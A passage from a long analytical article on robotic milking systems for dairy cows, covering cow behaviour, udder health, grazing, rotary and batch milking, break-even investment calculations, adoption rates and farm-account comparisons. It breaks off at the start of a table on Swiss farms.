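Healthy cows can have trouble reaching the robot too, because they have to compete for it. For *Milking time behavior of dairy cows in a free-flow automated milking system* (2022), Solano, Halbach and colleagues filmed a pen in Wisconsin where 59 cows shared one robot, and tracked 40 of them for two days. The tracked cows waited an average of 88 minutes a day, less than the roughly 2.7 hours that milking keeps cows in parlour herds out of their pen. But one cow waited five minutes a day and another more than five hours, and in 39 percent of visits to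 the waiting area, the cow left without entering the robot.

Some cows pushed past the end of a swinging gate and got in ahead of those in the fetch pen, where staff collect cows that are late for milking. Others came out of the robot and drove away the next in line. First-calf cows early in lactation waited about two hours a day. *Cow behaviour in AMS* (Shahhosseini, 2013) found that lower-ranked cows tended to spend longer in the waiting area, although the result fell just short of statistical significance. In Wisconsin, cows that waited two hours or more lay down for 9.5 hours a day, compared with 11.1 for the rest. Too little lying time raises the risk of lameness, and lame cows visit the robot less.

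The cows also visited most often at around nine in the morning, four in the afternoon and ten at night, and least often at around two in the morning and noon. A robot can therefore have a queue in the afternoon and stand idle in the middle of the night, and adding cows to fill the idle hours makes the queue longer.

### After the switch

Cows that have always gone to the parlour as a group must learn to visit the robot alone. In the herd Sandeen describes in *Transitioning to a new robotic milker*, cows that staff had to fetch averaged about 1.4 milkings a day, while others had up to 3.7. Older cows came less often than younger ones and their milk production fell more, but the herd's overall production stayed fairly steady. *Minimally Invasive Markers of Stress and Production Parameters in Dairy Cows* covers another herd, whose farmer reported that many cows kicked the robots at first. Lameness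 did not fall in that herd, though the researchers had expected it to because the cows no longer stood waiting for the parlour. The new layout left too little room for regular foot baths.

Tremblay and colleagues, three of whom worked for Lely, found that farms with robots in refitted barns produced less milk in the first four years than they did later, while farms with new barns showed no significant change over time. A farmer who saves on construction by refitting an old barn may therefore wait longer for the full yield.

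More frequent milking raises yield modestly. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which yield rose by about 9 percent when cows went from 2.1 to 3.2 milkings a day. If the effect is roughly proportional, a farm that moves from two milkings to 2.5 can expect about 4 percent more milk. A farm that already milks three times a day in a parlour would milk less often if it switched to robots. The cows on the Korean robot gave 4 to 7.5 percent more milk in the third month, but their milkings fell from 2.53 to 2.27 a day over the same period, so something else must have caused the increase. Farmers' impressions are weak evidence, since only 39 percent of those studied by Duplessis and colleagues correctly perceived how their yield had changed.

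Udder health got worse when early adopters switched to milking robots. The usual measure is the cell count, the number of cells (largely immune cells) per millilitre of milk. *Robotic milking and milk quality*, by de Koning, Slaghuis and van der Vorst, found small but significant increases in cell count, bacteria and free fatty acids on Dutch, German and Danish farms.

The rise in cell count after a switch to robots has since become smaller. In *Uiergezondheid op robotbedrijven in de lift* ("Udder health on robot farms on the rise"), van Drie (2021) reports that Wageningen researchers compared Dutch farms that switched between 2007 and 2019 with farms that kept a parlour. The count rose by 50,000 to 60,000 after switches early in that period, but by only about 20,000 after switches near the end. The researchers adjusted for the general improvement in Dutch herds. Suppliers and advisers credited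 quicker, more regular attachment and better guidance for new users.

However, new cases barely declined. In 2007 to 2009, the share of cows with a newly raised count was just over 3 percentage points higher on farms that had switched than on parlour farms, and later the gap was still more than 2 points. Bart van den Borne, one of the researchers, suspects that farmers get rid of cows with high counts before the robot arrives, which lowers the count in the tank but may not prevent new infections. He also points out that a contaminated set of cups can reach another 50 cows in a robot, but at most ten in a parlour.

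Comparisons of whole herds give mixed results. *What have we learned about milk quality and udder health* reports data from more than 3,000 farms in Ontario, where robot herds had slightly more bacteria in their milk than other herds but similar cell counts. In Sweden, according to *Incidence and duration of increased somatic cell count*, robots were associated with fewer raised cell counts in 2009 and more in 2011. Dutch cell counts fell from 2002 to 2018 and then rose. Fabri, Scherpenzeel and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining trends in bulk milk somatic cell count from dairy herds*, attribute the rise partly to the growing share of robot herds, along with older cows and larger herds. A sharp jump in 2022 had other causes, including a change in how the laboratory calibrated its test.

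Van Drie also cites a comparison of 42 robot farms with 254 parlour farms that found no difference in antibiotic use. A Dutch farmer in 2007 had good reason to worry about udder health, but the robots' disadvantage now looks too small to explain why so many farms still have no robot.

### Grazing and seasonal calving

A robot costs the same whether it milks 20 hours a day or five, so its owner needs a steady flow of cows day and night. Cows on pasture have farther to walk and tend to move as a group. Lessire, Hornick and Dufrasne (2022) note in *Effect of Minimum Milking Interval on Traffic and Milk Production of Cows* that several studies have combined robots with grazing successfully, but often with fewer milkings and less milk. Feed in the robot can bring cows in, but it is an added cost for farmers who graze their cows because grass is cheap feed.

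One remedy is to divide the pasture into three areas and open them in turn, so that cows walk past the robots each time they want fresh grass. Lely describes a farm in Tasmania that has used this method since 2024. The farm has four robots for about 280 cows, and its total milk production rose by 8 percent. Lely presumably picked a successful customer, but with 70 cows per robot, the robots clearly get enough visits.

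Seasonal calving is harder to work around. Where grass growth sets the calendar, as in Ireland and New Zealand, most farmers have the whole herd calve in spring and dry it off in winter. Take an invented herd of 72 cows, each of which gives milk for ten months of the year. If calvings are spread evenly, the number in milk at any time is

72 × 10 ÷ 12 = 60

and one box is enough. If all the cows calve in spring, all 72 need milking at once. The farmer has to buy a second box or overload the first, and for two months there is nothing to milk. In larger herds, where rounding matters less, the seasonal farmer needs about a fifth more boxes for the same number of cows.

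A seasonal farmer wastes less money on a parlour than on a robot, because a parlour stands empty most of the day anyway. The farmer also already has two months without milking, so a robot would save less work. Irish Farmers Journal's *A look inside the DeLaval Swedish headquarters* reports that robots are becoming the norm in mainland Europe, where cows mostly live indoors and give milk all year.

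### Robotic rotaries and batch milking

FDBusiness' *World's first robotic milking rotary introduced in Australia* reports that the first commercial example of DeLaval's robotic rotary is on the Dornauf family's farm at Quamby Brook, Tasmania. The design came from FutureDairy, an Australian research project that included DeLaval. Each of the rotary's five arms did one part of the job for every cow that came round. DeLaval says the rotary can do up to 1,600 milkings a day, about as many as eleven box robots at the rate Markey measured.

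The Dornaufs planned to let the cows come to be milked on their own, lured by feed, according to Dairy Exporter (2012). CommBank's *Dornauf Dairies case study* (2017) says the cows decided for themselves when to be milked, so that part of the plan worked. But *Three generations of dairy Dornaufs* (Manning, 2018) reports that in 2018 the family installed a different DeLaval rotary at Moltema, where people attach the cups and a robot only sprays the teats. The owners of a Swedish test farm with about 400 cows told AgWired that they still milked a few by hand and had kept all their staff. The design was also hard to scale up, according to Dairy Farmer (2021).

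GEA instead put an arm at every place on the platform. DairyNews.today's *Surprising pay-off from a $6m robotic dairy gamble* describes such a platform in Victoria, Australia, the only one in the southern hemisphere, where 40 arms milk 800 cows and one person can run the dairy. After three years, the owner told Rural News Group (2026) that there had been no major teething problems. The drawback is that each arm serves only 20 cows, while the arm of a box robot serves about 55.

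Batch milking uses ordinary box robots, but the cows don't choose when to visit them. Irish Farmers Journal's *A visit to the DeLaval headquarters in Sweden* explains that staff bring a large group of cows to a yard surrounded by robots, where each cow waits until one is free. Nobody has to search the barn for individual latecomers, and cows from distant paddocks walk in together. Dairy Farmer cites a farm in southern Italy where one worker and eight robots milk 450 cows. If each cow takes just over seven minutes, milking the whole herd once would take almost seven hours. A large rotary could do it in about an hour but would need several people.

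The method is still rare. Farmers Guardian's *World's largest batch milking farm* reports that 150 DeLaval robots worldwide work this way, in herds of 250 to 2,000 cows, and 24 of DeLaval's robots are on a single Danish farm. Another maker, GEA, launched a batch system in late 2025 that large farms can install without rebuilding (GEA, 2025).

### Fixing the remaining problems

Engineers have largely solved the problem of attaching the teat cups, at least for cows with well-shaped udders. Breeders have had less effect on the problems that remain. In the American data on 1,714 cows, inherited differences accounted for only 8 percent of the variation in kick-offs and 3 percent of the variation in incomplete milkings. They accounted for 55 percent of the variation in the speed of milk flow, so breeders could produce cows that spend less time in the milking box. But cows with genes for faster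 milking also tended to have genes for poorer udder health. Longer teats were associated with fewer kick-offs and incomplete milkings. Otherwise, selecting for udder shape seemed unlikely to make robotic milking much more efficient.

Barn design offers quicker gains. Solano and colleagues recommend a barrier beside the robot's entrance to protect the cow at the front of the queue, and an exit that leads away from the waiting cows. They also suggest keeping first-calf cows in a separate group and training them before they calve. Tremblay and colleagues found that each robot collected more milk in pens with two robots than in pens with one. Siewert, Salfer and Endres (2018) studied 33 farms in Minnesota and Wisconsin in *Factors associated with productivity on automatic milking system dairy farms*. They found that milk production per robot and per cow was higher on farms where a machine regularly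 pushed the feed back within the cows' reach.

A farmer can buy a feed pusher at any time. The other changes need space around the robot, which is easy to plan in a new barn and often expensive to create in an old one. Even in a good barn, someone has to look after lame cows and fetch cows that don't come to the robot. Under free traffic, the farmers in Markey's sample went to fetch cows more than twice a day.

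## Investment calculations: when a working robot is not worth buying

In 2026 a box robot costs an American farmer about $200,000. It saves hours of milking and often brings in some extra milk, but the farmer takes on loan payments, repairs and more expensive feed. Counting everything per year, the purchase pays when

hours saved × wage + value of extra milk > loan payments + repairs + extra feed

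The adoption threshold is the point where the two sides are equal. Solving for the wage gives

break-even wage = (loan payments + repairs + extra feed − value of extra milk) ÷ hours saved

A farmer who pays more than this for labour gains by buying.

### A farm with 120 cows

*Making the Switch to Robots* (Cabrera, 2026) works through the budget of a typical Wisconsin farm with 120 cows and a parlour. The farmer buys two robots for $400,000 and spends $50,000 to alter the barn, all on a ten-year loan at 7.5 percent. Milking work falls from 12 hours a day to 1.5, and each cow gives 5 percent more milk. Labour costs $20 an hour.

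| Per year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Labour saved (3,833 hours) | +$76,650 |
| Extra milk | +$31,536 |
| Loan payments | −$65,559 |
| Repairs | −$16,000 |
| Extra feed | −$6,570 |
| Net gain | +$20,057 |

The break-even wage is

($65,559 + $16,000 + $6,570 − $31,536) ÷ 3,833 = $14.77

so at $20 an hour the robots pay. Cabrera also lists electricity among the extra costs, but the sum matches his published result without any, so the true gain is probably a little smaller.

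The result depends heavily on how much milk production increases. Without the 5 percent increase, the break-even wage rises to $23 and the farm loses $11,479 a year. At $20 an hour, the farm needs about 1.8 percent more milk to break even. A farm that goes from two milkings a day to 2.5 can reasonably expect that much, but one that already milks three times a day can't.

The assumed labour saving may also be too high. Ag Proud's *Planning for the future*, an American farm magazine article, reports a survey in which about 8 percent of robot owners had saved no labour. Those who had replaced a parlour saved an average of 0.08 hours per hundredweight (45 kg) of milk, half as much as those who had replaced a pipeline. On Cabrera's farm, that rate would save about 8 hours a day instead of 10.5 and put the break-even wage at about $19, leaving almost no profit.

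### Herds of 40, 180 and 2,000 cows

The table below applies the same calculation to other herds. It keeps Cabrera's prices and yields and counts $225,000 per robot, including changes to the barn. It assumes that each robot serves up to 60 cows and needs 45 minutes of labour a day. In the three smaller herds, parlour milking takes six minutes of labour per cow per day, as on Cabrera's farm. In the largest, each milker handles 80 cows an hour, the upper end of the 75 to 80 that Ag Proud calls typical of conventional dairies, so milking 2,000 cows twice a day takes 50 hours of labour.

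| | 40 cows | 120 cows | 180 cows | 2,000 cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 34 |
| Loan payments per year | $32,779 | $65,559 | $98,338 | $1,114,497 |
| Repairs and extra feed | $10,190 | $22,570 | $33,855 | $381,500 |
| Value of extra milk | $10,512 | $31,536 | $47,304 | $525,600 |
| Hours saved per day | 3.25 | 10.5 | 15.75 | 24.5 |
| Break-even wage | $27.36 | $14.77 | $14.77 | $109 |

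The farmer with 40 cows pays for a whole robot but uses only two thirds of its capacity. A small farm probably spends more than six minutes a day per cow on milking, because setting up and washing take almost as long as they do for a bigger herd. If milking takes five hours a day instead of four, the break-even wage falls to about $21 an hour, which is still above the $20 that Cabrera's farmer pays.

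Growing a little doesn't solve the problem. A farm with 80 cows needs two robots, each serving 40 cows, so its break-even wage is also $27.36. An awkward herd size matters less on larger farms. A farm with 200 cows needs four robots, each serving 50 cows, and breaks even at a wage of $19.58.

The 2,000-cow farm runs its robots at almost full capacity, yet it has by far the highest break-even wage. Its parlour needs only a minute and a half of labour per cow per day and the robots need about 45 seconds, so the farmer pays for 34 robots to save about 45 seconds per cow per day. On the 120-cow farm, robots save more than five minutes. Even if the larger farm's parlour needed 50% more labour, for bringing in cows and cleaning, the break-even wage would be $54.

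Published simulations show the same pattern. *Dairy Robotic Milking Systems*, by Salfer, Endres and colleagues, compared robots with parlours at a wage of $16 an hour and found robots more profitable for herds of 120 and 240 cows. For 1,500 cows milked three times a day, the parlour earned $130,570 to $162,672 more a year, depending on how fast wages rose. The researchers attribute this mainly to how intensively each farm uses its equipment. The parlour for 120 cows ran four hours a day, while the one for 1,500 cows ran nearly all the time. They assumed 60 cows per robot on every farm, so the robots were fully used at every herd size.

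Their break-even wage for the 1,500-cow farm was $32.30 if wages rose 1 percent a year and cows gave slightly less milk with robots than in the parlour. With equal milk and wages rising 3 percent, it was $22.91. *Finances and returns for robotic dairies* (2017), a journal article on the same comparison, gives corresponding figures of $27.02 and $17.11 over 30 years rather than 20. All four figures are far below the $109 for 2,000 cows in the table above, mainly because the simulations seem to compare two new installations, while the table assumes the farmer would scrap a working parlour.

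Midsized American farms are the most likely to have robots because a family with 40 cows has too few to use a robot's full capacity, and the owner of a large dairy already milks with very little labour per cow.

### Price and service life

Robots haven't become much cheaper. They cost about $125,000 to $150,000 in 2002, according to *Investing in a robotic milking system* (2002), and $150,000 to $200,000 in the mid-2010s, according to Salfer and colleagues. The current price of $200,000 is lower than the 2002 price after inflation, but it has not halved since 2015, although SAC's chief executive predicted it would.

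A longer service life would help more than a modest discount. Utah State University Extension's *A Financial Analysis of Alternative Levels of Facility Investment* uses a price of $190,000, repairs of $7,000 a year, a life of 15 years and a resale value of $40,000. With those figures and the same 7.5 percent interest rate, the break-even wage on Cabrera's farm drops from $14.77 to about $9.

Salfer and colleagues calculated how long robots must last to match the profitability of a parlour on a 180-cow farm that has paid off its parlour and would put three robots in its existing barn. If each cow gives 2 lb (0.9 kg) more milk a day with robots, a lifespan of more than ten years is enough. If milk production doesn't change, the robots must last 13 years if each needs 45 minutes of work a day, and 17 years if each needs 75 minutes. If each cow gives 2 lb less, the parlour remains more profitable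 however long the robots last.

A robot that is profitable over 15 years may still leave the farmer unable to make loan payments in the early years. On Cabrera's farm the cash flow is positive from the start. But Larry Tranel, of Iowa State University, says in Ag Proud's *Cost comparison of robots to parlors* that cash flow from robots tends to be very negative for the first seven years and fairly good after that. In a set of slides, Tranel puts the effect on cash flow at anywhere from −$50,000 to +$20,000, and the net financial effect at −$25,000 to +$35,000. He adds $10,000 to $25,000 for quality of life, which is enough to outweigh many of the losses and justify buying.

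### The value of waiting

Even a robot that passes the break-even test may be worth postponing. Suppose Cabrera's farmer doesn't know whether the cows will give 5 percent more milk or none. The farm gains $20,057 a year with the extra milk and loses $11,479 a year without it. A neighbour with similar cows is installing the same robots, so the farmer will know in a year.

If both outcomes are equally likely, buying now brings an average gain of $4,289 a year. Over ten years, discounted at 7.5 percent, that is worth about $29,000 today. A farmer who waits buys only if the neighbour's cows give more milk. That offers an even chance of $20,057 a year for ten years, starting a year later:

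0.5 × $20,057 × 6.86 ÷ 1.075 = about $64,000

Receiving $1 a year for ten years is worth $6.86 today. Buying now would be profitable on average, but waiting is worth $35,000 more. Economists call the gain from delaying an irreversible purchase until the buyer knows more the option value of waiting.

By the ordinary budget, the farmer should buy if the chance of extra milk is above 36 percent. If the farmer can wait, the chance has to be above 89 percent to justify buying at once. At that threshold the average gain is about $16,600 a year, whereas the ordinary budget requires only a gain above zero. The example exaggerates the effect of being able to wait, because a neighbour's results would never settle the question completely.

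The calculation also assumes that the farmer can't resell the robots. Ag Proud's *Which dairy equipment has the best payback* reports that robots 6 to 10 years old sold for 50 to 70 percent of their original price, while a parlour of that age would fetch 10 to 20 percent. Its writer evidently sells milking equipment, and only two of the writer's customers had sold any robots. But the farmer in the example still owes about $418,000 after a year, and selling the robots for 60 percent of their original price would bring in only $240,000. Keeping them and losing $11,479 a year would be cheaper.

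Engel and Hyde (2003), in *A Real Options Analysis of Automatic Milking Systems*, applied this reasoning to American farmers whose existing milking system still worked. The most important uncertainty was how long the robot would last. Under their assumptions, buying was always the best choice if the robot was certain to outlast the system it replaced. Hyde, Stokes and Engel (2002), in *Optimal investment in an automatic milking system*, also found that the robot's lifespan mattered most, while the length of the loan, the method of depreciation and the farm's mix of debt and equity made little difference. So the return a farmer should require depends on the age of the parlour, and no single mark-up for uncertainty fits every farm.

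In Hyde and Engel's 2002 simulation, the source of the early prices above, a farm with 60 cows could pay up to $192,056 for a robot and still do as well financially as with a parlour. That was $42,000 to $67,000 more than a robot cost, but this margin had to cover any building work. Each additional year of robot life raised the break-even price by about $16,000, so a robot that failed about three or four years earlier than expected would eliminate the margin. Each additional year of parlour life lowered the break-even price by $5,000 to $6,000.

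In 2003 the oldest robots on commercial farms had been running for 11 years, so nobody could be sure that a robot would last 15. By 2019, Melkvee reports, Dutch farmers were replacing robots that were about 15 years old. Uncertainty about lifespan should therefore have become a weaker reason to wait. Farmers can still wait for a better model. Lely and DeLaval each launched one in 2018, so farmers who bought from them in 2017 got the older model.

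### The Noord-Holland model

*Modelling the adoption of automatic milking systems in Noord-Holland* (Floridi, Bartolini and colleagues, 2013) models when to buy milking robots for four typical farms in that Dutch province, with 27, 62, 106 and 213 cows. Each farm could buy robots in 2010–2013, or wait until 2014–2030 and buy only if conditions turned out well. In separate runs, the uncertain condition was the cost of labour, the price of milk or the annual payment farms receive from the European Union. The study also varied how much of the robot's price a subsidy covered.

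When labour costs were uncertain, the three smaller farms bought robots only if the subsidy covered 75 percent of the price, and then nearly always after waiting. The farm with 213 cows bought at once with a subsidy of 25 percent. When milk prices were uncertain, that farm waited unless the subsidy reached 75 percent. The farms with 62 and 106 cows then hardly ever bought without a subsidy, but always bought eventually if it covered half the price.

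The high subsidies follow mostly from the assumptions about the robot. It costs €241,443, serves 50 cows and lasts 8 years, while the farmer can keep the old equipment for 20 years without investing anything. The robot saves less than four hours of work per cow per year and adds 564 litres of milk. At €15.35 an hour and €0.34 a litre, the yearly benefit for 50 cows is

€2,955 (labour) + €9,588 (milk) − €4,054 (extra running costs) = €8,489

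The robot costs €30,180 a year over eight years, before interest. A subsidy would have to cover 72 percent of the price to close the gap, and the three smaller farms needed about that much when labour costs were uncertain. Cabrera, however, assumes that robots save 32 hours per cow per year, eight times as much.

Some of the model's option values are therefore misleading. With uncertain labour costs and no subsidy, the 62-cow farm was €303,570 better off if it didn't buy in the first period. But it never bought in the second period either, so none of this gain came from waiting for better information. It came from keeping the parlour.

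Dutch farmers went on to buy many more robots than the model would suggest. Some may have received subsidies, since the Dutch programme at the time offered 35 to 50 percent of the cost of an investment. But the model's assumed robot life of eight years was also too short, and many buyers must have saved more than four hours per cow. The model can't show whether the option to wait was still important, because for most of the farms the robot was a bad purchase even without any uncertainty.

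### Fitting robots into existing barns

Cabrera's $50,000 pays for gates, an office and milk lines in a barn that otherwise suits robots, but many farmers need a new barn. Uter (2023), in *Economic Assessment of Automated Milking Systems in Minnesota*, collected the costs of eight projects, seven of them new buildings. In 2022 prices, the robots cost an average of $195,760 each. The buildings cost an average of $1,318,087 per farm, in addition to the cost of one to four robots.

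Farmers who had milked in tie-stall or similar barns spent $1,779,149 on buildings, compared with $549,651 for those who already had a parlour. At 7.5 percent over 20 years, the higher figure means payments of about $175,000 a year, more than twice the value of the labour saved on Cabrera's farm. Not all of this cost should be attributed to the robots, because the farms that left stall barns grew from an average of 55 cows to 149, and the new buildings also housed the larger herd. For a small tie-stall farm, buying a robot often also means putting up new buildings and expanding the herd.

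Salfer and colleagues also priced a new barn for their 180-cow farm, with wider passages and machines that clear manure and push up feed. Payments came to about $101,000 a year for 20 years. Each cow would have to give 10 lb (4.5 kg) more milk a day before robots in such a barn were consistently more profitable than the old parlour.

A farmer who keeps the old barn has to fit the robots into its existing layout. According to Veeteelt's *Puzzelen met melkrobots in bestaande stallen* (2025) ("Puzzling with milking robots in existing barns"), the cheapest place is usually the old parlour, which often has a milk room next to it. But the parlour tends to be cramped, badly ventilated and up against an outside wall. Advisers prefer a more central spot, with at least four metres of free space in front of the robot and a separate area for 7 to 12 percent of the herd. In barns with solid floors, the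 manure scrapers limit where a robot can go. In Flanders, a halt on permits makes it hard to build an extension.

The Jochems family in Vlimmeren, Belgium, had 280 cows in two connected barns and wanted two robots in each, but the older barn had too little space. In 2023 they put four robots side by side in place of the newer barn's parlour. They moved the milk tank outdoors and turned its old room into part of the separation area. With the robots, the family no longer had to do three four-hour milkings a day.

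Farms with more than 200 cows often have an additional cost. Many of them feed all their cows the same mixed ration, made from ingredients they buy cheaply in bulk. With free cow traffic, the farmer has to give part of the feed in the robot, which can make the feed more expensive. Guided traffic avoids this but needs more space and gates.

### Three quarters of purchases, a quarter of farms

A farmer with a working parlour has to weigh the full cost of robots against the cost of running equipment that is already paid for. Once the parlour wears out, the farmer has to buy something anyway. Suppose a new parlour for Cabrera's 120-cow farm would cost $200,000 (an invented figure). Buying robots instead would save $29,137 a year in loan payments on the parlour, and the break-even wage for robots would fall from $14.77 to $7.16. Many farmers for whom robots are not worth buying today will therefore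 find them worth buying when the parlour needs replacing. How soon that happens depends on the replacement cycle, the usual time before equipment or buildings wear out and the owner chooses again.

In 2019, 670 of the 915 milking systems that Dutch farmers had delivered, renovated or extended were robots (73 percent), according to Melkvee's *73 procent nieuwe melksystemen is robot*. Side-by-side parlours, the most popular alternative, accounted for 129. But 16,808 systems were in use, so farmers made a new choice for only about 5 percent of them that year. Robots made up 26 percent of all systems in use.

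The share for 2021 comes from *Automatische melksystemen krijgen steeds meer de overhand* (van der Aa, 2021), and the earlier figures and those for the first four months of 2022 come from Melkvee. The figures up to 2018 are for systems sold and the later ones include renovations, so the two sets are only roughly comparable.

| Period | Robots as a share of purchases | Farms with robots |
|---|---|---|
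| 2017 | 42% | – |
| 2018, to mid-July | 59% | just over 4,000 |
| 2019 | 73% | 4,378 |
| 2021 | about 75% | 4,679 |
| 2022, January to April | 78% | 4,723 |

Robots made up a growing share of purchases, but the number of farms using them rose by only 44 in the year to May 2022. In 2019 the number of robot systems rose by only about 250, so Melkvee concludes that a large part of the 670 were replacements or renovations.

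That conclusion may go too far, because the two figures probably count different things. In the lists for 2018 and 2022, KOM counts delivered robots by the box, while the stock figure appears to be a number of farms. If the average buyer in 2019 installed two boxes, the 670 robots went to 335 farms. Robots would then have been chosen in 58 percent of 580 projects, and only 3.5 percent of the stock would have been open to choice. In that case, most of the robots probably did go to new users.

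Either way, slow turnover holds back even a very popular technology. If robots and parlours are equally likely to come up for replacement, then each year

new share = old share + turnover × (share of purchases − old share)

If robots had made up 73 percent of purchases from the first day, with 5.4 percent of milking systems replaced each year, they would still have taken 11 years to reach a third of farms and 21 years to reach half. With the lower estimates of 58 and 3.5 percent, reaching a third would have taken about 25 years.

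It actually took 30 years, counting from 1992. By this estimate, the replacement cycle alone could account for 11 to 25 of those years. The estimate leaves out farm closures, which shortened the lag. The remaining years reflect the many farmers who replaced their milking equipment in the 1990s and 2000s but chose another parlour while robots were still unreliable.

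## Farm accounts before and after adoption

In Cabrera's budget, a farm with 120 cows gains about $20,000 a year from robots, but the labour saving and the extra milk are assumptions. Farm accounts record what farmers earned and spent. Few studies of these accounts follow the same farms before and after they switch from parlours to robots. Most compare farms that have robots with farms that don't, and the two groups often differed before anyone bought a robot.

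### American farms with and without robots

McFadden and Raff used the US Department of Agriculture's dairy surveys from 2000, 2005, 2010, 2016 and 2021. Only the last two included questions about robots, and those two provided 2,253 usable farm records. If the sample mirrored the national adoption rates of 1 and 4 percent, only about 50 of those farms had robots.

Profit here means the net return per hundredweight of milk, which is the value of milk, cattle and other dairy income minus all costs. Those costs include the yearly cost of buildings and machinery, and a wage for the unpaid work of the farmer and family, based on what farmers earn in jobs off the farm. By this measure, American milk production has made a profit in only three years since 2000.

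Farms with robots differed from the others in many ways:

| Average, 2016 and 2021 | Farms with robots | Other farms |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 501 | 258 |
| Acres farmed | 793 | 469 |
| Age of newest barn | 9.4 years | 17 years |
| Net worth | $5.7 million | $3.4 million |
| People in the household | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Farmers with at least some college | 99% | 71% |
| Certified organic | 6% | 16% |

Some of these differences may result from buying the robots. For example, a farm may have a newer barn because it built one for them. The gap in total net worth mostly reflects herd size. Farms with robots had a net worth of about $11,400 per cow, compared with about $13,200 for the others.

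Comparing farms within the same size class removes part of the difference in herd size. The survey had too few robot farms with fewer than 50 cows to publish figures for them. Dollar amounts below are per hundredweight.

| | 50–149 cows, robots | 50–149 cows, others | 150–499 cows, robots | 150–499 cows, others | 500+ cows, robots | 500+ cows, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average herd | 117 | 82 | 264 | 259 | 1,628 | 1,642 |
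| Hired labour | 1.32 | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.10 | 2.36 | 2.48 |
| Unpaid labour | 5.30 | 9.22 | 1.71 | 2.53 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Feed | 8.55 | 13.85 | 11.73 | 12.31 | 11.31 | 11.79 |
| Buildings and machinery | 4.97 | 6.81 | 6.69 | 5.48 | 3.84 | 3.99 |
| Milk per cow (hundredweight a year) | 214 | 182 | 231 | 212 | 218 | 237 |
| Net return | −3.89 | −13.57 | −5.03 | −5.41 | 2.74 | −1.30 |

The difference in net return is statistically significant only in the smallest of these classes. In that class, net return was $9.68 higher on farms with robots, but robots can't explain most of the difference. Lower feed costs account for $5.30 of it. McFadden and Raff suggest that robots match rations better to each cow, but Cabrera budgets for higher feed costs with robots. Buildings and machinery also cost less on the robot farms, although the robots themselves are an added expense. The robot farms in this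 class had 43 percent more cows, which spreads fixed costs over more milk, and probably fewer of them were organic farms, where feed is expensive.

Midsized farms give a fairer comparison, because their herds were almost the same size with or without robots. Farms with robots spent $2.88 on hired and unpaid labour together, 38 percent less than the $4.63 on other farms. Their buildings and machinery cost $1.21 more, which offset most of the $1.75 saved on labour, although the $1.21 difference could be due to chance. Net returns were nearly the same, even though midsized farms are the most likely to have robots.

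Among the largest farms, those with robots spent slightly more on labour and got less milk per cow than those without. Of the farms with robots, 36 percent milked at least three times a day, compared with 61 percent of those without.

### The 13 percent estimate

McFadden and Raff first used an ordinary regression to separate the effect of robots from other differences between farms. It compared farms with the same herd size, costs, net worth and other characteristics, and allowed for differences between states and years. Robots were associated with a net return $1.00 per hundredweight higher, or 4 percent of the milk price. If robots had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time.

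A regression can't control for things the survey doesn't measure, such as a farmer's skill or interest in technology. The researchers therefore used an endogenous treatment effects model, which has two equations. The first predicts whether a farm has robots from its acreage, net worth, use of a parlour, labour costs and feed costs. The second estimates net return from predicted adoption and the ordinary regression's controls. The model also estimates how the unexplained parts of the two equations are related. Farms that were more likely to have robots than their characteristics suggested also tended to earn less than expected. This would mean that the ordinary regression understates the benefit, and the corrected estimate rises to $3.15.

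The $3.15 increase in net returns is 13 percent of the milk price, $23.65, although McFadden and Raff summarise it as a 13 percent increase in net returns. A percentage of net returns would mean little, since average net returns were negative in most groups.

The correction depends heavily on the model's assumptions. This kind of correction is most convincing when something affects whether a farm buys a robot but does not directly affect its profit, such as a robot dealership happening to open nearby. Here, nearly everything that predicts adoption also affects profit directly. The first equation also treats low labour costs as a predictor of having robots, although they may be a result of having them.

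Both regressions also hold costs per hundredweight constant, so, as McFadden and Raff point out, any gain must come through revenue or productivity. The estimate therefore leaves out the cost of the robot and the labour savings that are the main reason to buy one. It also largely leaves out the benefit of higher yields, because more milk per cow mainly lowers the cost of each hundredweight. That leaves mostly a higher milk price or more income from cattle and other sources, and it's hard to see how robots would raise those by $3.15.

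The amount is also large compared with the budgets. A farm with 120 cows that each give 214 hundredweight would earn an extra $81,000 a year, while Cabrera values the additional milk on a farm of that size at $31,536. The ordinary estimate of $1.00 per hundredweight, which is statistically weak but more believable, comes to about $26,000.

### European accounts

*Effects Of Automatic Milking And Conventional Milking On The Profitability* compared the 2003 accounts of 31 Dutch farms that had adopted milking robots early with those of 31 conventional farms. The robot farms used 29 percent less labour, but their revenue was €7,899 lower, and they had €15,566 less to cover rent, depreciation, interest, labour and profit.

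Whether they were worse off depends on the value of the saved hours. At €15.35 an hour, the wage in the Noord-Holland model, a farm would have to save about 1,000 hours a year to make up the €15,566, not counting any extra cost of the robot. A 2007 article by the same researchers, which McFadden and Raff cite, found no significant difference between robot farms and other farms in the margin left after feed, livestock and land costs, but the margin per full-time worker was higher on the robot farms.

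Steeneveld and colleagues (2012) compared 63 Dutch farms that had robots with 337 that didn't. The two groups were similar in herd size and other general characteristics. Capital costs were 26 percent higher with robots, at €12.71 per 100 kg of milk compared with €10.10 without. The researchers also measured technical efficiency, which compares each farm with those that produce the most from the same inputs and gives the best farms a score of 1. The robot farms averaged 0.76, slightly but not significantly lower than the others. Revenue after the cost of materials didn't differ either.

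The Finnish evidence on whether milking robots raise profits is mixed. In *Profitability of and Reasons for Adopting Automatic Milking Systems*, Latvala and Pyykkonen estimated that robots saved about 30 percent of the hours spent on animal husbandry and found a higher net profit than with a parlour. But Ag Proud's *Thinking about buying robots* cites a Finnish study in which conventional farms were more profitable than farms with robots in 2005 and 2006, with no difference in 2007. The farms with robots may have caught up because the machines improved or because farmers learned to use them.

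Norwegian farm accounts support the idea that farmers need time to learn to use milking robots. *Profitability on dairy farms with automatic milking systems* (Hansen, Herje and Hova, 2019) used data from more than a thousand farms and applied kernel matching, which gives conventional farms more weight the more closely they resemble the robot farms. Robots became the more profitable choice only on farms with at least 35 to 40 cows, and only after about four years. Robot farms, especially the larger ones, had higher milk revenue, but they also had higher production costs.

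The threshold fits the Norwegian adoption counts. Herds without a robot average about 19 cows, about half the size at which Hansen and colleagues found an advantage.

*Profitability of Swiss Dairy Farms with Different Milking Systems* (Schmid, 2023) used the 2020 accounts of 455 farms, of which 217 had parlours, 214 used buckets or pipelines, and 24 had robots. The averages below are for lowland farms, because only the lowlands had enough robots for a comparison. A livestock unit is roughly one adult cow.

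| Swiss lowland farms, 2020 | Robots | Parlour | Bucket or pipeline |
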